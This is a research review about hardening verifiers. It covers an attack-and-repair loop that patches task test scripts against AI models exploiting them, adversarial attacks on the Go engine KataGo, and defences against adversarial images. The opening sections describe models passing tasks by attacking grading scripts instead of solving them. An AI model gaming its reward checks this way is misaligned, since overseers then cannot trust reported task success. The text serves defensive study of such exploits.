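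In one bug-fixing task, the loop fixed a weakness that a single repair left in place. Both methods replaced the agent's tests with protected ones, but the single repair still relied on a comparison function that submitted code could replace. In the loop, the hacker attacked the repaired script through that function, and the fixer removed it. Opus 5, given the test code, then successfully attacked the single repair in all three attempts and the loop's version in none. Nobody could have collected the hacker's second attack in advance, because it targeted code that the first repair had added.

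However, the loop cost six times as much ($153 against $25 for all the tasks), and Zeng and colleagues say that this limits how much of the gap they can attribute to adaptation. By round 2, the loop had already overtaken the single repair, at 18.3% without help and 76.8% with the code. If every round cost the same, two rounds would cost about $20, though early rounds probably cost more because more tasks are still active. So adaptation probably explains some of the difference, but the experiment does not show how much.

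Without the checks, the single repair looked better because Opus 5's success with the test code fell to 72.5%, but the honest success rate also fell, from 93.8% to 83.0%.

### What the loop depends on

Zeng and colleagues also removed one component at a time and reran all 15 rounds. When the hacker could not read the test code, the rounds helped very little. Opus 5's success rate fell only from 96.1% to 91.2% with the code, and from 30.1% to 25.8% without help. Luna on its own apparently finds few exploits that Opus 5 would use. When the fixer could not change the list of files that enter the sandbox, Opus 5 with the code succeeded 86.6% of the time. Without the sandbox, known exploits still worked in 82.0% of attempts after 15 rounds of patches. Patching programs one by one was much less effective than moving the tests out of the attacker's reach.

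The three checks on patches overlap. Removing any one of them lowered honest success by at most 3.6 points, and removing the patch review or the fresh honest attempt did not lower it at all. The 20-point drop described earlier occurred only when all three were removed.

### Nearly solved and mostly open

The three attack rates in the last row of the Terminal Bench table range from 5% to 63%, even though they are all for the same scripts. The gap was wider on KernelBench, where GPT-5.6 Terra hardened 53 tasks. Opus 5 then failed every time when it had no help and when it was given known exploits. When it was given the test code, it succeeded in 81.1% of attempts and broke 47 of the 53 scripts at least once. The June study also reached 0% on KernelBench, but its test attackers never saw the test code.

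The sandbox explains why a list of known exploits no longer helps. The other two conditions differ because an unaided attacker has to guess where the tests fall short of the task, while an attacker with the code can read it to find out. Suppose a task asks for a health report on 40 disks and the script checks only six. An attacker who can read the script fills in those six correctly and invents the rest. One who can't read it doesn't know which six matter, and getting all six right by guesswork may be harder than doing the task.

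The success rate with the code is therefore a better measure of how many holes remain, while the rate without it better reflects how easy they are to find. Opus 5 broke 73 of the 102 Terminal Bench scripts at least once in three attempts with the code, and 18 without it, so at least 55 scripts had an exploit that it missed without the code. Hardening cut success by 83% without the code and by 36% with it. It hid far more holes than it closed, which is the middle of the three possible outcomes of hardening.

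The June researchers consider the test without the code the realistic one, because a model in evaluation or training sees only the task. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a prover in reinforcement learning gets a reward after every attempt and can use it to learn about the hidden tests. Neither study gave its unaided attackers such feedback on Terminal Bench. The 12% probably understates what a prover would eventually achieve in training, while the 63% overstates it, since some exploits depend on details that nobody would guess. The June researchers expect the gap to matter less when the hacker and the model in training are alike, because they would tend to miss the same exploits.

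Neither study trained a model on the hardened scripts. The developers of Avalon-M1 ran attack and repair alongside real training, with their own models as the attackers. They had audited their environments beforehand, but *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes the training itself as the real test. During the run they merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks, some of which leaked the answers and others of which were broken. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar routine. Before training, an agent checks each environment for known exploits and searches for new ones, and audits continue until training ends.

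## Why did new attacks still beat adversarially trained Go engines?

Zeng and colleagues ended their attack-and-repair loop after 15 rounds in a single study, but the hardening of KataGo has gone on for much longer. Its creator, David Wu, began training the engine against a known attack in December 2022, and over the next year and a half researchers trained new attackers against the improved versions. Go also favours the defender. KataGo plays far better than any human, attackers can only make legal moves, and the rules settle who won, so nobody has to judge whether an attack succeeded.

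### Groups that form a loop

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

A cyclic group is one whose stones form a closed loop, usually around some of the opponent's stones. In the attack that Wang and colleagues discovered, the adversary gets KataGo to build such a loop, surrounds it from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. Amateurs can stop the attack by capturing the small group inside the loop first.

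In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that players judge whether an eye is real by a rule of thumb about the four points at its corners, which fails for a group that loops back on itself. Loops are also very rare in KataGo's training games, so its network misjudges them by extrapolating from ordinary groups.

### How to train an adversary against a frozen engine

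KataGo's neural network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search then plays out promising moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. Each step of this search is called a visit, so the number of visits per move measures how much the engine searches. With one visit, KataGo plays directly from its network, without searching ahead. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at about 64 visits for a recent network, and Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 visits made the 2022 version much stronger than the best human players.

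KataGo learned Go by playing both sides of its training games. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. It used 600 visits per move, and when its search reached a position where KataGo was to play, it ran KataGo's network to predict the reply. This required running the network on any position, but not access to its weights. The adversary started with random weights and would have lost nearly every game to the full engine, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, the researchers moved it to stronger versions, and then to versions with more search.

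Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead on points. After only 20 GPU-days of training, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo's code that forbids passing until a pass can no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched engine.

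When the attack was repeated against the patched engine, the adversary this time found the cyclic exploit. Trained with about a tenth of the computing power that went into KataGo, it won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where KataGo needs over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The attack also worked on engines the adversary had never played, though much less often. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat anyone.

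### Training on the attack positions

Wu defended KataGo by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with a cyclic attack already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against hardened networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different version of the same exploit.

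Tseng and colleagues continued with networks from December 2023 and May 2024. The table shows the main results. The last column is the total computing power used for the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, divided by the total used for KataGo.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute relative to KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
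| 2022, not hardened | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The gift attack belongs to a different class of exploit. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. The adversary that found this exploit started from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, which had not yet learned the cyclic attack. The exploit depends on shallow search and works much less well at high visit counts.

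In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the December cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, that cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, down from a 91% win rate. Both tests used old adversaries, but a new cyclic adversary, which builds a larger, oblong loop, won most of its games against the same network.

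Wang and colleagues had thought that much more adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo take an impractical amount of computing power, because retraining their adversary took more per percentage point of win rate than the first attack had. But the computing power needed did not rise across the later attacks. Breaking the May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 networks took 1,155, 1,098 and 293 GPU-days of additional training, and the attack that used the fewest GPU-days had the highest win rate at 4,096 visits. All three attacks started from earlier cyclic adversaries, so these figures measure the computing power needed to adapt a known exploit, not to find one. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December adversary trained slowly partly because of its training schedule and bad luck.

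Hardening did make the attacks less effective. The unhardened network lost 72% of games at ten million visits, whereas the hardened May 2024 network lost 56% at only 65,536 visits. The December adversary almost always built nearly the same shape inside the loop, which suggested to the researchers that fewer variants of the attack still worked.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's official training uses hand-picked positions, and ordinary playing strength remains its main goal. Tseng and colleagues also ran their own training loop, which resembles verifier training more closely. They started with the unhardened 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the engine trained until its win rate against the latest adversary levelled off, and the adversary then trained against the new, frozen engine. The engine played the adversary in 18% of its training games and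 itself in the rest.

After nine rounds, the researchers matched every adversary against every version of the engine. With 16 or more visits per move, each version typically beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. At 256 visits, each version soon won over 95% of games against its training opponent. The engine kept its earlier defences, probably because the training data was large enough to hold games from all previous rounds. Each adversary usually beat the version it had trained against and all the earlier ones, but lost to the next version. The engine was therefore not relearning old defences each time an old attack returned.

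After every round, the engine would have looked close to robust in a test on all the attacks collected so far. The next adversary usually still beat it, except in rounds five, six and eight, when the adversary had probably got stuck in training.

The final engine faced three adversaries it had not trained against. One was the ninth adversary of the loop. The other two were new and had never played the engine's intermediate versions. One of these started from the early, non-cyclic checkpoint and the other from the original cyclic adversary.

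| Adversary | Engine's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute relative to the engine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the loop | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth in the loop | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New, from early checkpoint | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New, from early checkpoint | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| New, from original adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| New, from original adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

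The ninth adversary shows that the engine was still vulnerable at 4,096 visits, although results from the two new adversaries alone might suggest it was nearly safe. The ninth adversary never trained against more than 512 visits, but its exploit still worked in 42% of games at 65,536. The new adversaries had stopped improving when the researchers ended their training, but this is weak evidence that the engine was safe, because the original cyclic adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against high visit counts.

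All the adversaries used cyclic attacks, but the attacks differed in the size and position of the loop, and above all in the group inside it. The second adversary built a very large inner group, while the ninth built a small diamond. These differences hardly matter to a person, because capturing the inner group in time defeats every variant. Tseng and colleagues call an engine "human-robust" if no opponent can put it in a position where a competent person would consistently do substantially better. None of their hardened engines meets this standard, because amateurs can stop the attacks virtually every time.

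The defence also made the engine somewhat weaker in ordinary play. In games at 4,096 visits, the unhardened network beat the final engine 66% of the time.

### What the compute percentages include

The percentages in the tables understate how much compute the attacks took relative to the defence. For the engine that went through nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues count 28,296 GPU-days. Their tables divide this into 21,681 for the original KataGo network, 282 for training the defender, and 6,333 for the original adversary and the first eight adversaries of the loop. More than three-quarters of the total therefore went into learning to play Go.

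The new adversary that started from the early checkpoint took 1,401 GPU-days to train. This is 5% of the engine's total compute, five times the compute used to train the defender, and 21% of the compute used for hardening once the loop's adversaries are included. The last comparison is probably the most relevant for a developer deciding whether to harden a working system. It favours the attacker at 512 visits, but not at 4,096.

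The 26% figure for the ninth adversary includes the compute used to train all the earlier adversaries. Its own round of training took 1,005 GPU-days, but that round could not have started without the strategies those adversaries had learned.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their cyclic adversary used 14% as much training compute as KataGo. Tseng and colleagues put it at 10% because they estimate that KataGo took more compute to train. The best-known result against the hardened KataGo, a 92% win rate with 8% of the compute spent on the defence, also looks inconsistent with the 75% and 9% in the table. The 8% matches the May 2024 adversary's additional training since the original adversary (1,448 GPU-days) divided by KataGo's training since the defence began (18,412 GPU-days). The 92% presumably refers to a lower visit count.

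### A different kind of network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local way to judge whether a group is safe, one that fails on large loops. A vision transformer can relate any two parts of the board directly, so if Wu was right, it might not have this weakness.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch using only self-play games. They estimate that it reached top human level at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After more training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

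In this case, the adversary took 2,632 GPU-days in total to train, more than four times the transformer's 563, although only 409 of the adversary's GPU-days went into adapting it to the transformer. The result still shows that convolution isn't the only cause of the weakness. The researchers acknowledge that a much deeper transformer or some other design might remove it.

### Why each defence stayed narrow

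Tseng and colleagues blame poor generalisation and too little variety in training. The engine saw many games decided by loops, but it learned to handle particular loops rather than the general principle. The problem may start with the engine training against itself, because an engine that only plays an opponent with its own blind spots is unlikely to discover them. The nine rounds of adversarial training added only one adversary each, and each adversary was a modified copy of the last.

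Adding more adversaries took too much compute. Training the adversaries in the loop took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as training the defender. The ratio is still about 15 without the ninth adversary, which no defender trained against. By the sixth round, the researchers were cutting the adversaries' training short, and they doubt that a defender learns much from training against such weak adversaries.

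The study's most hopeful finding is that the engine needed only 8 to 85 GPU-days per round to learn to beat a fixed adversary. If defending against any one attack takes so little compute, training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect the engine completely. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend ways of finding varied attacks with less compute, as well as training methods that maintain a population of opponents.

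Whether training on a collection of attacks would work depends on how many attacks it would need. In an interview with Go Magic, Wu explains that fights between groups vary in the number of liberties on each side, which liberties the groups share, the size of the eyes and the number of groups involved, and that these variations can combine. He expects that even after training on a large set of cyclic examples, the network would still fail on some configuration with a big enough loop and unusual enough details. Humans, he notes, usually need only a few examples to understand the idea. If the network has to see a large share of the combinations, it won't help much that each attack takes few resources to produce.

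### Results since the nine rounds

The evidence from later engines is encouraging, but it comes from recorded attacks, not new ones trained against those engines. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, and a purely convolutional network of the same depth, on a million human games. On 24 recorded games of the original cyclic adversary, the probability of a successful attack was 23.9% for the mixed network and 70.4% for the convolutional one. The mixed network was also the better player, and it was less vulnerable to these attacks without any adversarial training.

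According to Wu, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved because no one knows how to make a network reliable on such positions. By August 2026, the KataGo project had also released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei, an online Go analysis service, reports that these are much stronger and misread complicated fights less often. But greater strength alone did not protect earlier versions of KataGo, and only an adversary trained against the new networks could show whether cyclic attacks still work.

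### What carries over to verifiers

Of the two exploits that Wang and colleagues found, one was fixed with a rule and the other was only reduced by training on examples. The rule against early passing stopped the first adversary completely and barely affected KataGo's strength, as the patched engine won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one at 2,048 visits. Years of training on examples have reduced the cyclic weakness but not removed it. Similarly, a rule that a verifier accepts an answer only from a single marked field removes the exploits that depend on listing many answers, while training on examples of such lists may only teach the verifier to reject lists of the kind it has seen. However, many weaknesses of learned verifiers, like the cyclic one in Go, can't be fixed with a simple rule.

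In checkability training, too, each verifier trains on the solutions from all earlier rounds. The cross-table suggests that a verifier's good results against those earlier provers are weak evidence of how it will do against the next one.

Verifiers can do something roughly like search by reasoning for longer or combining several judgements of the same solution. In Go, more search always made the attacks less successful, but the best exploits still worked against engines that searched 128 times as much as the ones they had trained against. If verifiers behave similarly, spending more effort on each solution would make attacks harder but would not guarantee safety. An exploit found against a verifier that spends little effort might still work when it spends more.

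The Go results may overstate how quickly a prover would find an exploit, because the Go adversaries could run the engine's network on any position, whereas a prover in reinforcement learning usually sees only its reward. However, a prover has far more freedom than a player limited to legal moves.

Perhaps the most practical lesson comes from comparing how long the attackers trained. The test attackers in the checkability experiments trained for at most twice as long as the provers in each round, but the new Go adversary that started from the early checkpoint trained for more than four times as long as the defender had in all nine rounds combined.

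## What became of the defences against adversarial images?

The set of allowed attacks on an image classifier can be written in one line, whereas nobody could list every position that a Go adversary might create. Researchers have used this advantage to build and attack hundreds of defences for image classifiers.

An adversarial image is a picture altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, such as trucks and airplanes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of hardened classifiers, includes for comparison an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of the test pictures correctly. When an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, the network's accuracy falls to 0%.

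### The norm ball

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 32 × 32 pixels. Let $\delta$ be the list of changes that the attacker makes to them, on a scale where the darkest value is 0 and the brightest is 1. Researchers usually measure its size with one of two norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

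The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A norm ball is the set of all changes whose norm is at most some limit $\varepsilon$. The usual limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2.

The ℓ∞ ball around one picture contains up to about $10^{3780}$ other pictures, since each of the 3,072 values can take 17 settings. That is far too many to check one by one, but it is always clear whether a picture belongs to the set and what its correct label is. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls overlap only partly. Changing every value by 8 steps gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, well outside the ℓ2 ball. Changing a single value by 100 steps gives an ℓ2 length of 0.39, which is inside the ℓ2 ball but far outside the ℓ∞ one.

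Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack. An attack can miss some adversarial images, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value.

### Four re-evaluations

Between 2017 and 2020, four studies attacked published defences again. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined detectors, which try to reject adversarial images instead of labelling them correctly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) covered defences accepted at one conference that year that were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* covered defences from three conferences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce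 and Hein, 2020) introduced an automatic test, AutoAttack, and applied it to classifiers from 35 papers.

| Study | Defences tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 detectors | Attacks evaded all 10. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 defences | Attacks broke six completely and one partly. Two kept their claimed robustness |
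| *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* | 13 defences | Attacks got past all 13 |
| Croce and Hein | 49 networks without random components | Robust accuracy was lower than claimed for 48, and more than 10 points lower for 13 |

Most of the original evaluations were too favourable, for reasons that also apply to verifiers. These counts do not mean that every defence was worthless, however, since a drop of three points is very different from a drop to zero.

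### Why the original tests had looked good

The simplest reason was that the inventors had tested against weak attacks, or against attacks that weren't designed to evade the defence. One of the ten detectors, by Grosse and colleagues, resembles a verifier after a single round of adversarial training. They generated adversarial images and retrained the classifier to put them in a class of their own. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that it caught 98.5% of new images from the attack used to make its training data. They then attacked the retrained network directly and succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average. Another detector caught 99% of the images from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

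Some detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset instead of a general property of attacks. In the same set of handwritten digits, the border pixels are nearly always exactly black. A typical attack changes them slightly, so a detector based on the statistics of the whole picture seemed to work well. An attacker can evade it by leaving those pixels alone. In CIFAR-10, which has no such borders, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between original and attacked images. The prover's "tell" in checkability training is the same problem.

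A less obvious reason concerns how attacks search. An attacker with full access to a network can calculate its gradient, which shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's loss. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss on picture $x$ with true label $y$, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function moves every value up or down by $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ brings the picture back into the ball whenever a step has left it.

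An attack that follows the gradient fails if a defence makes the gradient useless, even though adversarial images still exist. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients, and seven of the nine defences they examined relied on it. Some included a step with no gradient, some added randomness that made a single gradient misleading, and some ran such a long calculation that the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded. A sneaky prover faces a similar obstacle when the verifier outputs only "accept" or "reject".

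Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the value usually leaves the row unchanged, which destroys the gradient. Its inventors combined the encoding with adversarial training, using an attack adapted to it, and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when they calculated gradients, and robust accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding reached about 50% in the same comparison. The encoded network had learned to withstand a weak attack, and was less robust than a network trained against a strong attack without the encoding.

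In the original paper, images made to fool a different network cut the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while an attacker with full access cut it only to 80%, a common sign that the full-access attack was badly run.

### Adaptive attacks that missed

By 2020 nearly all inventors of new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* still broke all 13 defences it examined. Their inventors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out what it would take to break their own.

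Of the 13 defences, the most relevant to verifiers is a set of adversarially trained detectors, one for each class. Each detector learns to give high scores to pictures of its own class and low scores to altered pictures of other classes. In one version, an ordinary classifier proposes a label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the picture. The original test used an attack that first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors. But once the classifier has labelled a picture "truck", an attack only needs to fool the truck detector, so this one wasted much of the change it was allowed to make to the picture. A corrected attack chose one wrong label at a time and raised only that detector's score. With the system set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In a second version, which used the detectors'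 scores alone, it fell from 55% to 37%, less than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

The researchers had expected this defence to survive because its design was simple and its evaluation was careful. The flaw was in the attacker's objective, and a sneaky prover with a badly chosen reward could similarly make a verifier look more robust than it is.

Several of the 13 inventors had also claimed that their method improved adversarial training. In one case, the new attack cut the robust accuracy of the method combined with adversarial training from 50% to 32%, while a network of the same design with adversarial training alone reaches over 40%. As with thermometer encoding, this was probably because the attack used in training could not find the worst images.

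Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a test that would not depend on the evaluator's skill. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as fooled if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, improved to shrink the step size automatically when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change to the picture that alters the label. The fourth tries random changes and uses no gradients.

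The two gradient attacks differ in the loss they try to raise. The usual loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true label. Its gradient is

$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the raw score for label $i$. If the network is very confident, $p_y$ is almost 1 and the other probabilities are almost 0, so the computer may round the whole expression to zero. Multiplying all the raw scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing a single label. Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides one difference between scores by another, which cancels the constant.

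Measured accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of attack. One network kept 89.48% accuracy under the attack with the usual loss, but 0% under the attack with the new loss. Another network deliberately disrupts gradients, and its inventors had reported 52.4% accuracy. The random search left 20.44%, and all four attacks together left 18.50%. RobustBench now lists 7.40% for that network, after a longer attack.

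*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and this last case supports that conclusion. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack only as a minimum test. It is still very useful, because it would have exposed most of the inflated claims before publication without being adapted to any defence.

### What held inside the ball

Later attacks only slightly reduced the robustness claimed for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues failed to reduce it, and Croce and Hein report that AutoAttack later lowered the CIFAR-10 network's reported robust accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04%. RobustBench still listed 44.04% in April 2026, eight years after the defence's conference publication.

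The AutoAttack result is the best evidence so far that adversarial training can protect against attacks outside the training set. The network trained only on projected gradient descent, while AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients and another with a different objective. These searches are equivalent to held-out attack families for a verifier, and the protection carried over to them almost completely.

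One likely reason is that the training attack came close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points within the allowed distance of the same picture, and it ended at similar loss values nearly every time. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not find much more damaging images, although isolated ones might exist. They also generated new adversarial images against the current network throughout training, instead of relying on a batch collected once. Training a sneaky prover is far slower and gives much less assurance of finding the worst solution, as the adversaries that got stuck in Go suggest. Network size also mattered, since resisting strong attacks took far more capacity than labelling ordinary pictures.

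However, a network that keeps its claimed robustness of 44% still fails on most of the test pictures under attack. Attacks could change the label on about half of the pictures that the network had labelled correctly. Later work improved on this, mainly with larger networks and more training data. In RobustBench's copy of 2 April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on unaltered pictures. Its training data included 300 million synthetic images. An attacker can still fool it on about a fifth of the pictures it gets right. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the leading figures a day later were 42.66% and 75.22%. The newest entries in the CIFAR-10 table date from 2024.

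*RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks so that new defences do not simply adapt to AutoAttack. These submissions have changed the ranking. One entry would lead the CIFAR-10 table on its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but an attack designed around its added component lowered that score to 73.10%. Another entry's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

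Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary pictures, which is the counterpart of a verifier losing completeness. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this loss of accuracy for 186 adversarially trained models. For the ℓ∞ ball on CIFAR-10, they were on average about 8 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and 14 on CIFAR-100, counting only models with an exact match. The RobustBench leader does better than the average but is still almost 6 points less accurate than the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which reaches 99.5%.

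### What happens outside it

The min-max objective covers only changes inside the ball, but an attacker can make changes outside it. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training on ℓ∞ changes alone gives limited protection under other measures of distance. For example, training only on changes of up to 8 steps per value does not include a change of 100 steps to one value, even though a person would recognise the picture just as easily.

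*Auto-ART* (2026) reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" averaging 23.5 percentage points for ten networks on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard. This is presumably the accuracy the networks lose when the attacker can choose among several norms. If so, a network with 66% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and an average gap would keep little more than 40%.

Norm balls also leave out most changes that keep a picture's subject the same, such as rotation, fog or warping. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019, later revised), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues tested classifiers on 18 new attacks that no norm ball describes. They found that standard measures of robustness poorly predicted how classifiers did on these attacks, and that some other training methods beat the standard ones. Their test holds out whole attack families, so it is closer than AutoAttack to the problem a verifier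 faces.

An obvious remedy is to train on several kinds of change at once, which Tramèr and Boneh tried in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). The resulting networks withstood more kinds of attack, but were less robust to each kind than a network trained on that kind alone. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some trade-off of this sort is unavoidable in a simple statistical model of the data. The proof is a reason not to assume that a network can learn to resist several kinds of attack without losing some robustness to each, though it does not settle the question for real images, let alone for verifiers.

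### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change in the ball can alter the label of a particular picture. One method tracks the lowest and highest value each unit of the network could take for any picture in the ball. If a unit computes $2a-b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.2 and 0.4, its output must lie between 0.4 and 1.0. The calculation continues through all the layers. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is still above the highest possible score for every other label, no attack in the ball, including one that nobody has invented yet, can change the label.

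The ranges tend to become too wide as they pass through the layers, because the method treats $a$ and $b$ as independent even when they depend on the same pixels. A network has to be trained to keep them narrow, and this training lowers its accuracy. RobustBench lists one such network for CIFAR-10. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24%, and AutoAttack measures 32.64%, so the proof and the attack both failed on only about 40 of the 10,000 test pictures. But the network labels just 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

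Randomised smoothing avoids this calculation and works with larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label appears with probability at least $p>1/2$, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

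$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, $R$ is 0.32. More noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise. In practice $p$ comes from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

Both guarantees apply only inside the ball, and neither ensures that the original label was right. An equivalent certificate for a verifier would have to cover every wrong solution to a problem, and those solutions do not all lie within a fixed distance of any one point.

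### Is rejecting easier than labelling?

A verifier can reject whatever looks suspicious, but Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that, in one sense, this is not much easier than labelling an altered picture correctly.

Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on some picture $x$. This means that it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and that for every picture within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ it either gives the correct label or rejects. It is then possible to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$:

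1. Take an altered picture $\hat{x}$ that lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the original $x$.
2. Search all pictures within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts. The search cannot fail, because $x$ itself is in that region and the detector accepts it.
3. Return the label of the accepted picture, $x'$. Since $x'$ is at most $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ away from $x$, the original system must either reject it or label it correctly, and it did not reject it.

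The search would take impossibly long in practice, but the theorem is useful for checking claims about detectors. If somebody reports a detector with 80% robust accuracy at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that a classifier with 80% at 8/255 exists and that the detector's inventors have in effect already trained it. Such a classifier would beat the best figure on RobustBench, so it is more likely that the detector's evaluation was too weak. Tramèr applied this check to more than a dozen published detectors and found that most of their claims implied classifiers far better than any known.

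The theorem carries over to verifiers only loosely, because it depends on a distance between pictures. A similar argument works without one. Anyone with a perfectly sound and complete verifier can solve a problem by trying every possible solution until the verifier accepts one. The search is again infeasible, and many problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find, so checking can still be easier than solving in practice. But the argument does suggest that if a verifier has a near-perfect score on attacks and couldn't plausibly know that much about the subject, the attacks were probably too easy.

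### The same pattern in language models

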